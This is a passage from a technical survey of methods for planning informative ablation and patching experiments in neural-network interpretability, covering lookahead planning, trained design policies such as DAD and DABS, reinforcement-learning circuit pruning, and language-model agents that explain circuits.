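An experimenter's state is a belief state, and there are far more belief states than squares on a grid. If the experimenter rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, four hypotheses have 286 possible belief states, which would fit easily in a table, but 144 hypotheses have about $1.4\times10^{15}$. Paul and colleagues also apply their method to grids that the agent can observe only imperfectly, using a table indexed by the latest observation. An experimenter who used such a table would choose each intervention based only on the last result.

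*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same trade-off for planning in general. The computation in classical dynamic programming grows with the number of states, which rules it out for a game such as Go, with about $10^{170}$ positions. Kearns and colleagues proved in 2002 that an agent with a simulator can plan almost optimally using a number of simulated steps that doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon. Planning over belief states likewise requires either a very large table of states or a very large search tree.

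Some branches lead to the same belief state because the order of the runs doesn't affect the posterior. Merging these branches and leaving out repeated ablations reduces the 23.9 million branches for three heads to about 3.9 million belief states. At a horizon of four, the reduction is about 25-fold, but 275 million belief states remain. Planning one step further therefore takes less computation with merging, but the number of belief states still grows rapidly with the horizon.

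Interventions could also be planned with software for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of decisions in which the agent cannot see the true state and has to rely on a belief state. However, Huan and Marzouk point out that many of the best POMDP solvers assume the value of a belief state is made up of flat pieces, while information gain produces curved values. They also note that exact calculation with a stored table is practical only when the variables are discrete and have few possible outcomes.

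Those solvers can become usable if the reward is the probability of naming the right hypothesis at the end, instead of the number of bits gained, because the value then consists of flat pieces. In the four-feature case with a budget of two, a researcher following the better plan names the right feature every time. A researcher who chooses one step at a time by information gain names it 87.5% of the time, because they sometimes have to guess between features 3 and 4. This reward gives no credit for narrowing a long list unless that improves the final guess, so it suits a researcher who needs one answer more than one who wants to keep investigating.

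There may be no general method of exact planning that avoids exponential time. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) studies Markov decision processes, in which actions change a state and bring rewards. It proves that deciding whether any fixed sequence of actions reaches a given expected reward is NP-complete, even with only two actions to choose from at each step. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture, is true, any exact algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon on some of these problems. The proof relies on actions that move the agent between states. Ablations don't do this to a network, so the proof doesn't settle how hard it is to choose them.

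Particular experiments can be much easier. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 features carries a behaviour, all are equally likely, and the researcher can ablate any set of them with clean results. The number of possible sets is $2^{1000}$, so no program could list the menu even for one step. But the features are interchangeable, so the belief state reduces to a single number, $r$, the number of features still in question. If $W(r)$ is the smallest average number of runs needed to find the right one, then $W(1)=0$ and

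$$W(r)=1+\min_{1\le k\le r/2}\Bigl[\tfrac{k}{r}\,W(k)+\tfrac{r-k}{r}\,W(r-k)\Bigr],$$

where $k$ is the number of remaining features to ablate together. Filling in this table up to $r=1{,}000$ takes about 250,000 comparisons and gives an average of 9.98 runs, with no limit on how far ahead the plan looks. If the prior probabilities differ, as they would if they came from attribution scores, the researcher has to keep track of which features remain and not just how many. The table would then need an entry for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible sets.

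## Cheaper ways of looking ahead

Exact planning works through every possible intervention, result and follow-up, so methods that need less computing have to leave something out. A planner can ignore the chance to react to later results, follow only some of the branches, estimate the value of a belief state instead of calculating it, or do most of the computing before the experiment starts. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on tuning problems, simulated surveys and simulated laboratory experiments, so the gains may not carry over to circuits.

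### Plan a batch, run one item, plan again

A batch is easier to plan than an adaptive policy because it has no branches. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, use batches to choose experiments one at a time:

1. Find the best batch for all the runs that remain.
2. Run one item from it.
3. Update the probabilities and return to step 1 with one run fewer.

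Step 1 treats all the remaining runs as fixed, although the researcher will in fact see each result before choosing the next run. With two runs left, the batch score of an intervention $a$ is its own expected gain plus the gain of the single follow-up that does best on average. Exact planning allows a different follow-up for each result $y$, which can only help:

$$\max_{a'}\sum_y p(y\mid b,a)\,\mathrm{EIG}(a'\mid b_{a,y})\;\le\;\sum_y p(y\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'}\mathrm{EIG}(a'\mid b_{a,y}).$$

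The batch score is therefore never above the exact value. It is never below the one-step gain either, because a follow-up cannot have a negative expected gain. In the four-feature case with a budget of two, the scores in bits are:

| First intervention | One-step gain | Batch score | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate 1 and 2 together | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Ablate 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ablate 3 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

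A closer estimate doesn't guarantee a better choice. The best batch contains the joint ablation and the ablation of feature 1. Their scores tie, so a researcher could still ablate feature 1 first and do no better than with one-step choice.

Jiang and colleagues considered three ways to choose an item: taking the one with the highest immediate gain, drawing at random in proportion to immediate gain, and drawing at random with equal chances. Taking the highest repeats the one-step mistake in the four-feature case. Drawing in proportion to gain also fails in the earlier example with a localising run, because that run has no immediate gain and so is never drawn. A researcher could instead calculate the exact two-step value for only the items in the batch, which gives the right first run in both examples. For a batch of two heads out of 144, this takes 1,152 branches instead of 82,944.

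Finding the best batch can also require a large search. A greedy search, which builds the batch one intervention at a time, finds the best batch in both examples. To choose three heads out of 144, it scores 429 sets instead of all 487,344 possible sets of three.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method mostly on Bayesian optimisation, where the aim is to find the highest point of a function in few evaluations. They measured how much of the gap between the best starting value and the true maximum each method closed. On nine hard test functions, expected improvement, a popular one-step rule, closed 55.5% of the gap on average. Planning batches of 12 and picking one item at random, with probability proportional to its immediate gain, closed 63.5%. With batches of ten, the random pick closed 62.6%, while always taking the item with the highest immediate gain closed 57.9%.

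Jiang and colleagues chose the nine functions from a set of 31 because expected improvement did poorly on them, so the difference probably overstates the usual benefit. On seven more realistic tasks, such as tuning machine-learning models, the one-step rule closed 77.9% of the gap and batches of six closed 83.1%. Batches of eight closed only 80.6%, and on one robot-pushing task batches of three or four did worse than the one-step rule. Jiang and colleagues warn that planning too far ahead can hurt because the model used for planning is never quite right.

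### Follow only some branches

Tree search keeps the adaptive plan but searches only part of the tree. A planner can skip some branches without missing the best plan, because a run with two possible outcomes gains at most one bit and no plan can gain more than the remaining uncertainty. In the four-feature case, a planner that evaluates the joint ablation first finds a value of 1.75 bits, which is all the uncertainty there is, so it can stop. These limits are much less useful when there are many interventions to choose from. With 144 equally likely heads, ablating any one of them gains about 0.06 bits, so a limit of one bit per run is too loose to rule out any branches.

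Planners therefore usually drop branches that might matter. Sophisticated inference, the version of active inference that updates beliefs after each imagined observation, can save computation by ignoring unlikely observations and unpromising actions. Ignoring unlikely observations is fairly safe. If an observation has a probability of 1% and three runs with yes-or-no outcomes would follow it, that branch adds at most 0.03 bits to the plan's value.

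Ignoring unpromising actions is riskier, because a planner often ranks actions by their immediate score. With 100 features and a localising run to choose from, the localising run has the lowest immediate gain. A planner that expands only the ten highest-scoring interventions would leave out the better plan, which is to localise first, and would do no better than one-step choice.

Monte Carlo tree search, which some active-inference planners use, explores by simulation:

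1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the current belief state.
2. Simulate a sequence of interventions, using that hypothesis to generate the results. Favour interventions with a high average score so far, but add a bonus for those with few trials. Once the sequence leaves the part of the tree already explored, finish it with a quick rule such as one-step choice.
3. Score the sequence by the base-2 logarithm of the hypothesis's final probability divided by its starting probability, and update the averages along the path.
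4. After a set number of simulations, run the first intervention that the simulations chose most often.

The score in step 3 averages to the expected information gain. In the four-feature case, the plan that starts with the joint ablation scores 1, 2, 3 or 3 bits, depending on which feature is correct. The average of these scores, weighted by the prior probabilities, is 1.75 bits.

The method is approximate, and how much computation it saves depends on the shape of the tree. With 144 heads and two outcomes each, trying every follow-up to every first result once takes 41,472 simulations. That is half the number of branches in the exact two-step plan, and the resulting averages would still be very rough. A list of features to choose from is also much longer than the seven actions in Champion and colleagues' task, and many features may look about equally promising.

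Rollout is better suited to long menus. For each possible first intervention, the planner simulates results, uses one-step choice for all the remaining runs and averages the total gain. With 144 heads, ten runs and 100 simulated sequences for each first intervention, the planner scores about 19 million interventions, whereas exact planning would have about $4\times10^{24}$ branches. Rollout can undervalue a first run whose benefit appears only after a second preparatory run, because the simulation uses one-step choice for all the later decisions.

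On the seven realistic tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that rolling out two steps closed 83.3% of the gap. Planning batches of six closed about as much and took far less time per choice.

### Estimate the value of a belief state

A planner can also stop looking ahead early and estimate how much information the remaining runs would bring. Huan and Marzouk do this with approximate dynamic programming. They simulate many experiments to collect belief states that a researcher might reach. They work backward from the last run, calculating the value of the best next experiment at each state and fitting a regression that predicts this value from the state. The regression for each run supplies the future values for the run before it. They then simulate more experiments with the improved policy and refit the regressions, which makes the estimates most accurate in the states that a good policy visits.

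Huan and Marzouk checked the method against exact answers for a linear model with Gaussian noise. The method also did better than both batch and one-step design on the nonlinear problem of finding the source of a spreading contaminant from sensor readings.

The method gives only approximate values, and how well it works depends on how the regression describes a belief state. In the localising example, the localising run makes the next test far more informative but leaves the uncertainty about the question unchanged. A regression based only on that uncertainty would assign the same value to the belief states before and after the run, so it would show no benefit from localising. The regression must also include how sure the researcher is about the location.

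Huan and Marzouk represented probabilities on a grid, which suits problems with a few unknown quantities. Representing a separate probability for each of thousands of features this way would be much harder, so a researcher would have to choose a few summaries and hope they included whatever made later runs valuable.

### Train a policy before the experiment

Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, does its planning before the experiment starts. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, describe how it trains a neural network, called the policy network, to choose experiments. The input is the list of experiments and results so far, and the output is the next experiment. Training repeats the following steps many times:

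1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta_0$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a whole experiment, with the policy network choosing each run and $\theta_0$ generating the results.
3. Score the record $D$ of runs and results by how much better $\theta_0$ explains it than a typical hypothesis does.
4. Adjust the policy network to raise the average score.

The score in step 3 is

$$\log_2\frac{p(D\mid\theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(D\mid\theta_\ell)},$$

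where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ are other hypotheses drawn from the prior. By Bayes' rule, this approximates the score in Monte Carlo tree search. Its average is never above the true expected gain, and no single score can exceed $\log_2(L+1)$, because the numerator is also one of the terms in the sum. Hedman and colleagues used 1,023 comparison hypotheses in training, which caps the score at ten bits. A search among 50 million pairs of features starts with about 26 bits of uncertainty, so the training score could not tell an excellent policy from a merely good one. For a short list of hypotheses, a researcher can sum over the whole list and avoid the cap.

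Step 4 is easiest when experiments vary continuously, because a small change in the experiment then causes a small change in the score. When choosing from a list of separate ablations, a researcher can instead use a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that raises the probability of choices that led to high scores in simulated experiments. Hedman and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning versions of DAD are better suited to such lists.

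During the real experiment, the policy network makes each choice in one forward pass. But it has to handle every history that might arise, and its training may have included very few like the actual one.

In their tests, training ahead did not always beat one-step choice, which recalculates after every answer. In a simulated 20-question survey of how people trade money now against more money later, DAD's total information gain was 4.78, compared with 4.45 for a one-step method built for this problem. In a simulated ten-question survey that asked people to compare two baskets of goods on a sliding scale, DAD gained only 10.18, compared with 13.33 for one-step choice. Answers on this scale pile up at its two ends, and Hedman and colleagues think this often trapped the training in a poor solution.

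### Retrain the policy partway through

Hedman and colleagues therefore keep training the policy during the experiment. Their method, Step-DAD, starts with an ordinary DAD policy. After some of the runs, it computes the posterior, uses it as a new prior and trains the policy further for the remaining runs. This extra training no longer has to cover histories that the results have ruled out.

In the survey about money now or later, retraining after ten questions raised the total gain from 4.78 to 6.71 while adding only 1% to the training. This improvement was much larger than DAD's original lead over one-step choice. In the survey with baskets of goods, Step-DAD reached 13.88 and one-step choice reached 13.33, but their error margins overlap, so there is no clear evidence that Step-DAD did better.

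Retraining worked best shortly after the midpoint, when there were enough results to learn from and enough runs left to benefit. In a task of locating a hidden signal source with ten measurements, about a minute of extra computing produced a significant improvement. Hedman and colleagues did not compare either policy with one-step choice on that task.

One experiment tested what happens when the prior is wrong. As the true locations moved away from those used in training, the fixed policy's information gain fell almost to zero. Step-DAD gained more at every degree of mismatch and still gained some information at the largest. This matters for circuits because attribution scores, a likely source of priors, can be badly wrong. Retraining also helps when the number of questions changes. When the survey about money ran for 40 questions instead of the planned 20, the fixed policy gained at most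 2.1 after the tenth question, while a policy retrained after the fifth and tenth gained at least 4.6.

### Screening many factors with few runs

Researchers have tested learned policies on various problems, and factor screening is probably the closest to choosing among features. The aim is to find the few active factors in a long list, using runs that can each set every factor to high or low. Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) train a policy for this problem in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*. A researcher could treat each feature as a factor, with "high" for intact and "low" for ablated, and use the logit difference as the response. Each run would then jointly ablate some subset of the features.

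Their method, DABS, assumes that the response is a sum of effects plus noise:

$$y=\sum_k\beta_k x_k+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j+\varepsilon,\qquad x_k=\pm1.$$

The first sum contains the main effects, where a factor's main effect is its average effect over all the settings of the others. The second contains the interactions between pairs of factors. The prior makes most effects close to zero and allows an interaction only when both of its factors have active main effects.

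That last rule might seem to exclude backups, since ablating either of two backups alone changes nothing. But a main effect here is an average over runs that may also ablate the partner. If either A or B is enough to keep a score of 1, and the score is 0 without both, then

$$y=\tfrac34+\tfrac14x_A+\tfrac14x_B-\tfrac14x_Ax_B.$$

Both main effects are active and as large as the interaction, so the rule allows such a pair. Three backups would also produce a three-way interaction, which the model leaves out. The larger problem is that ablating many features at once may disrupt the network in ways that no sum of main effects and pairwise interactions can describe.

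DABS trains its policy much as DAD does, but scores it only on identifying the active factors, not on measuring their effects. Under the model's assumptions, adapting to results cannot help with the measurements once the researcher knows which factors are active. The information about effect sizes is then

$$\tfrac12\log_2\det\bigl(I+\mathrm{diag}(\tau^2)\,X^\top X\bigr),$$

where $X$ lists the settings of all the runs, including products for pairs, and $\tau^2$ holds the prior variances of the effects relative to the noise. The results do not appear in the formula, so a fixed design can do just as well. Lejeune Herman and colleagues therefore predict that adapting pays mainly when there are fewer runs than effects to screen.

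They tested this on simulated data, with settings based on three published experiments. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of active effects that a method finds with the share of its reported effects that are truly active. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task | DABS | One-step choice | Best fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 factors, 4 runs | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 15 factors, 16 runs | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
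| 26 factors, 16 runs | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Pairs among 6 factors, 14 runs | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Pairs among 8 factors, 24 runs | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The three methods were indistinguishable with 15 factors and ten or more runs, and with 16 runs and up to about 16 factors. For pairs of factors, DABS had a clear lead only with six factors and a middling number of runs. With that many runs, it could identify the active factors early and use the remaining runs to test pairs among them. With very few runs, a much simpler method, which repeatedly discards the factors with the smallest estimated effects, did better than all three. It scored 0.29 with 15 factors and four runs.

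The result for 26 factors may exaggerate the value of looking ahead. There are 67 million ways to set 26 factors, and with ten or more factors the one-step method scored only a random sample of the possible settings. Some of its deficit could therefore come from a poor search for the best next run. The comparison with six factors is fairer, because there are only 64 settings and the one-step method could check them all.

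The policy could still work well when its assumptions were somewhat wrong. In a test with ten factors and eight runs, Lejeune Herman and colleagues trained it with an average of 20% of factors active. It did better than the fixed design when 20% to 40% were active, about as well at 10%, and worse at 50%. Training also required a penalty to keep the policy's outputs moderate. Without it, the policy chose nearly the same settings every time, and its F1 score fell from 0.28 to 0.07.

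Training the policy for 20 factors and 16 runs took about 45 minutes on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, or about $10^{14}$ operations per second, the chip could run GPT-2 small on a short sentence about 50 million times in 45 minutes. That is enough to ablate every one of the roughly one million subsets of 20 features on about 50 prompts, so training the policy for a single use on GPT-2 small would make little sense. The same computation allows only about 100,000 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the policy might be worthwhile for a model of that size. It might also be worthwhile if a researcher can reuse it for many behaviours.

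DABS is also hard to scale up. The version used for the larger tests stopped at 26 factors because its input grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of factors. A different way of encoding past results avoids this growth and scored higher on the ten-factor problem (0.33 against 0.28). Lejeune Herman and colleagues have not shown that it works for hundreds of factors.

### Planning for a causal question

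The method of Zhang and colleagues, which scores experiments by what they reveal about a chosen question, also relies on a policy trained in simulation. Each training round draws a new causal system from the prior, simulates a full sequence of interventions on it and computes the true answer to the question. A second network learns to predict that answer from the results, and the policy learns to choose interventions that make the predictions more accurate. Because both train at the same time, the policy might learn to choose interventions whose results are easier for the second network to interpret, even when others would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule this out.

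Tests compared the trained policy with Soft-CBED, a one-step rule, on recovering the whole causal graph. They used simulated linear systems with 30 variables and 15 rounds of intervention, and 20-variable systems based on gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*, with ten rounds. The trained policy recovered the graphs more accurately in both. In the 30-variable systems, it was at first only as accurate as some of its competitors but did better than them as results accumulated, as one would expect if early choices made later ones more useful. However, Soft-CBED also searches for good interventions differently, so the planning horizon may not explain the whole difference.

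In tests on specific causal questions with an unknown graph, Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with random choice and with a policy trained to learn the whole graph, but not with a one-step rule. The second comparison shows the benefit of aiming at the right question, since both policies looked ahead. Their method also changes only one variable per intervention, and they leave joint changes to future work. A researcher looking for backups in a network would need joint changes from the start.

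### What would simulate a circuit?

Training a policy requires a simulator that can produce plausible systems and predict how each would respond to an intervention. DABS was trained for 30,000 steps with up to 6,000 simulated experiments in each, or up to 180 million in total. A computer can run these simulations quickly for a linear model of a chemical process, but interpretability has no established simulator of this kind.

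Such a simulator would have to generate many possible circuits and include self-repair. For each circuit, it would specify which features matter, whether they add up, back each other up or work only together, and how much their effects vary between prompts. The network under study can't replace the simulator, because it has only one true explanation. A policy trained on that network alone would learn which interventions suit its particular circuit, and training it would take far more interventions than it was meant to save. Small transformers with known circuits, like the 17 that Yin and colleagues used, could supply some examples, but there are few of them and their circuits may be much simpler than those in a large language model.

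A researcher could write a simulator by hand that generates random sparse circuits with backups and suppressors, but the real circuit may be unlike any of them. Zhang and colleagues report that their method degrades gradually under moderate mismatches between the simulator and the real system, but they list a large mismatch as a limitation. Retraining on real results, as in Step-DAD, helps only if the simulator can produce something close to the true circuit.

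Alternatively, a program can learn the candidate explanations from data. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, did this for simulated agents that learn by trial and error which of several options brings rewards. Their system trains many sparse neural networks to reproduce the agent's choices so far, and keeps a varied set of those that fit well. It then searches for a schedule of rewards on which these models disagree most. For $K$ models, the disagreement is

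$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\bigl(\ell_{ii}-\ell_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-probability that model $j$ gives to behaviour simulated from model $i$. After running the experiment, the system trains a new set of models on all the data.

With two kinds of agent, ATLAS needed five to ten times fewer experiments than random schedules to find accurate models, and its models more often had the right internal structure. But Éltető and colleagues note that other researchers have found cases where random experiments do better than chosen ones because the candidate models are wrong.

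The equivalent in interpretability would be to train small, sparse models on the ablation results so far and use them to predict the next ones. ATLAS plans only one experiment per cycle, but a planner could use the same models to simulate longer sequences. A long plan might soon become outdated, though, because each new result leads to a new set of models, and the later steps would be designed to distinguish between explanations the researcher no longer holds.

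## What has been tried on neural networks

Tests on actual networks are much rarer than simulations, and few involve choosing interventions for the information they provide. Interventional Separation Selection, the method tried on the coloured digits, chooses interventions to separate rival explanations, but it plans only one step ahead. Most other adaptive systems are built for other purposes, such as damaging a behaviour, shrinking a circuit or describing a component in words, so their results are hard to use as evidence for or against planning.

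### Rewarding damage

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applied it to GPT-2 small. In the first version, from May 2026, the policy ablated single attention heads, choosing 50 per episode from the model's 144. Khadka tried it on induction (continuing a repeated sequence), the Mary-and-John task and docstring completion (predicting the next argument name in the description of a Python function). The reward was the damage each ablation did to the behaviour.

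The ablation expected to do the most damage may not be the one expected to give the most information. Suppose a researcher thinks ablating head A has a 95% chance of lowering the score by 3 logits and a 5% chance of having no effect, while ablating head B is equally likely to lower the score by 1 logit or not at all. The expected damage is 2.85 logits for A and 0.5 logits for B, but the expected information gain is 0.29 bits for A and 1 bit for B. A policy rewarded for damage picks A, and the result will most likely confirm what the researcher already believed.

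Even an informative ablation may show only that a head matters, not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends interventions for which competing accounts predict different results. In its zebra finch example, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

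Khadka's first version also included "best-of-K planning", which scores K candidate heads at each pick and takes the best. This compares more candidates but doesn't look further ahead, because the score covers only the immediate ablation. Unlike the planners described earlier, which predict results, best-of-K has to run the network to measure the damage from ablating each candidate.

With K set to five, an episode can score up to 250 candidates. Ablating every head once takes only 144 runs on the same prompts and gives the exact ranking. A program that saved its scores would never need more than 144 runs, but if it reached 144 it would have ablated every head anyway.

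The comparison with random choice was also uneven. The random baseline scored the same for every value of K, so it did not benefit from the extra candidates. If an episode never picks the same head twice, 50 random picks include the most damaging head 35% of the time. Scoring five random candidates at each pick and keeping the best would find it in about 89% of episodes, without any training.

Even ablating every head one at a time missed some of the most important ones. Head 6 in layer 9, one of the three name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit, ranked 138th, as one would expect if its backups compensate for its loss. Yet it ranked in the top three when Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the heads one at a time. Patching can make a head write the wrong name, which is probably harder for the backups to correct than a missing signal. No ordering of single ablations would have found this head,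 and a policy trained on single-head damage would learn to avoid it.

### Learning to prune a circuit

In a revised version of *MechRL*, the policy removes connections (edges) and is rewarded for preserving the behaviour. Khadka first ranks GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, and keeps the top 3,000. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness $f$ of the remaining network. A value of 1 means the remaining network predicts the same next-word probabilities as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than with every edge cut.

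The reward for each step is the change in

$$\Phi(f,k)=w\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{K}\Bigr)-\lambda\max(0,\tau-f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is now the 3,000 on the shortlist, and $\tau$ is the target faithfulness. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between a small circuit and a faithful one. With $w=1$ and $\lambda=10$, for example, cutting 30 edges earns 0.01, and a fall in faithfulness to 0.001 below the target cancels it.

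The rewards in an episode sum to the final value of $\Phi$ minus its initial value, ignoring any discount on later rewards and small penalties for cutting an edge twice. This total depends only on the final circuit, so training can favour a cut whose benefit comes several steps later. The policy therefore has a horizon longer than one step, but it learns which cuts to favour from past episodes and doesn't compare future sequences when it chooses a cut.

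Cuts also remain in place for the rest of the episode, so each test runs on a network already changed by earlier cuts. As with ACDC, the order of the cuts can affect which redundant edges survive. This is a reason to plan the cuts ahead, and it would not apply if every ablation started from the intact network. But the procedure imposes this restriction, and a researcher could instead restore any edge before the next run.

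Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of the Mary-and-John task, docstring completion and a task about which years can follow a given one. Khadka then froze the policy and tried it on seven new behaviours, running it a small number of times on each and keeping the most faithful circuit. A short period of further training improved most of the results, as these five behaviours show:

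| New behaviour | Frozen policy: faithfulness | Frozen policy: edges | After more training: faithfulness | After more training: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 0.997 | 628 | 0.995 | 390 |
| Simple syllogisms | 0.826 | 1,175 | 0.920 | 290 |
| Syllogisms with opposites | 0.847 | 779 | 0.943 | 700 |
| Capitals of countries | 0.843 | 753 | 0.892 | 650 |
| Multiple choice | 0.874 | 819 | 0.933 | 700 |

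Six of the seven behaviours have published circuits, with 44 named components in total. The frozen policy's circuits included 42 of them. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because a circuit of several hundred edges can include many of the model's heads. Random circuits of the same size reproduced none of the behaviour, which is better evidence.

Khadka acknowledges that the policy does worse than a separate search for each behaviour on both circuit size and computation. Its advantage is that it can be reused. The comparison doesn't show how much looking ahead helps, because the methods also differ in many other ways. Neither version of *MechRL* tracks the probabilities of rival explanations, so a small and faithful circuit may still leave the researcher unsure how the behaviour works.

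### A network's experiments on itself

To calculate expected information gain, a researcher needs to know what each hypothesis predicts for interventions that nobody has run. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, uses a method called self-interventional learning to make related predictions. A program ablates parts of a network, records how much the output changes, and fits a predictor to the results to estimate the effects of other ablations.

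The main tests used an artificial system with 24 components, whose roles Tomaszewski knew but the predictor did not. It included three redundant pairs, in which either component was enough, and three complementary pairs, in which both were needed. If $C$ is the size of the change in the output, the interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is

$$J_{ij}=C(\{i,j\})-C(\{i\})-C(\{j\}).$$

The interaction is large and positive for a redundant pair and negative for a complementary one.

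In one experiment, the program ran all 24 single ablations and then between 4 and 56 of the 276 possible pairs. As the number of pairs rose, the average prediction error for pairs it had not run fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. These figures are averages over 30 versions of the system.

The program chose those pairs at random. Tomaszewski also tried ranking them by a weighted score that combined similar connections, correlated activations and large single effects with some randomness. Neither method changed its order in response to the pair results, so both were closer to a batch than to an adaptive policy. The weighted score did no better than random choice, and often did worse when there were few pairs. Tomaszewski suggests that the score gave the predictor an unrepresentative sample to learn from.

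This result shows that a plausible rule for picking pairs can do worse than picking them at random, so any such rule needs to be compared with random picking over the same number of runs. The result isn't evidence against expected information gain, which the score did not calculate.

A separate experiment used 56 pairs chosen with the weighted score, plus eight runs in which one component replaced another. The predictor's average error on new interventions was 0.027, compared with 0.041 for a predictor trained only on single ablations. But adding the two single effects gave an error of 0.004, because most pairs barely interacted. On a set of pairs chosen for their interactions, adding gave an error of 0.054, compared with 0.028 for the first predictor. The predictor trained only on single ablations had the lowest error on that set, 0.021, so the pair results did not help everywhere.

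The pair results did help identify redundancy. Tomaszewski measured this with average precision, which is 1 when all the true pairs are ranked first. It was 0.54 for redundant pairs, compared with 0.01 when pairs were ranked by the sum of their single effects. For complementary pairs it was 0.02, and the predictor got the sign of the interaction right 18% of the time. A researcher who used the predictor to choose joint ablations might therefore find many backups but few components that work only together.

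Tomaszewski then tested whether the predictions led to better choices. In each trial, a program had to switch off one of six pairs while changing the output as little as possible. The table shows the average regret, where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst:

| Trials | Trained predictor | Added single effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Redundant pairs | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Complementary pairs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
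| Ordinary pairs | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Random choice had a regret of 0.38. The overall difference between the trained predictor and the simple sum of single effects was not statistically clear. The predictor was much better where redundancy mattered but much worse on ordinary pairs, which suggests using the sum by default and the predictor for suspected backups.

A related experiment on trained image classifiers compared two ways of choosing repairs that protect a network against damage, allowing each the same number of trial repairs. One used a learned model to predict which repairs would help, and the other chose only among repairs it had tried. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, damaged networks were 0.55 percentage points more accurate with the learned model than with the other method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the difference was 0.03 points, indistinguishable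 from zero. The experiment tested whether the learned model helps, not how far ahead to plan.

### Language-model agents

Some recent systems leave the choice of experiment to a language-model agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built one called HyVE. A researcher gives it a circuit that has already been located and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component in turn, the agent then

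1. writes a plan and code for observing the component, and summarises what the code returns;
2. proposes a hypothesis about the component's role;
3. writes a plan and code for an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, such as an ablation or a patch;
4. moves on if the result supports the hypothesis, and otherwise returns to step 2 with the refuted hypothesis on record.

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers whose circuits they knew by construction, with 163 components in all. The transformers perform simple tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, and most are less likely than a famous circuit to appear in the language model's training data. HyVE had to assign each component one of five role labels, describe it in words and work out the task. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. The table gives the results with four different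 language models running the agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The agent looks better when judged on role labels than on descriptions. One label, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components, so a program that always chose it would score 0.44 without running anything. Descriptions are harder to guess, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them.

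The stronger language models' first hypotheses usually fitted the observations. More failures came from the tests than from the hypotheses, because the plan was incomplete, the code did not run or the agent never settled the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only about half of its code ran, a problem that better experiment selection would not have fixed.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. HyVE explained eight of the ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six correctly and three partly with GPT-5.4. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the results suggest that the method can work outside purpose-built networks.

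These results compare language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing ways of choosing experiments. Its agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, also studies one component at a time. In each round, the agent reviews the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component on six published circuit analyses, including the Mary-and-John circuit.

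The alternative was a one-shot system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of results, including patches from ten randomly chosen prompts, and asked for an explanation straight away. In the terms used earlier, the agent followed an adaptive policy and the one-shot system used a batch. Both did about equally well at matching the published explanations. Even here, Haklay and colleagues did not match the number of experiments between the two systems, and they did not design the fixed batch to be informative.

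### What the agents' scores measure

The equal scores could also reflect a weak test, since an agent that already knows the answer has little to gain from a well-chosen intervention. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. For another task, Claude had no clear memory of the published result but still guessed an algorithm close to it.

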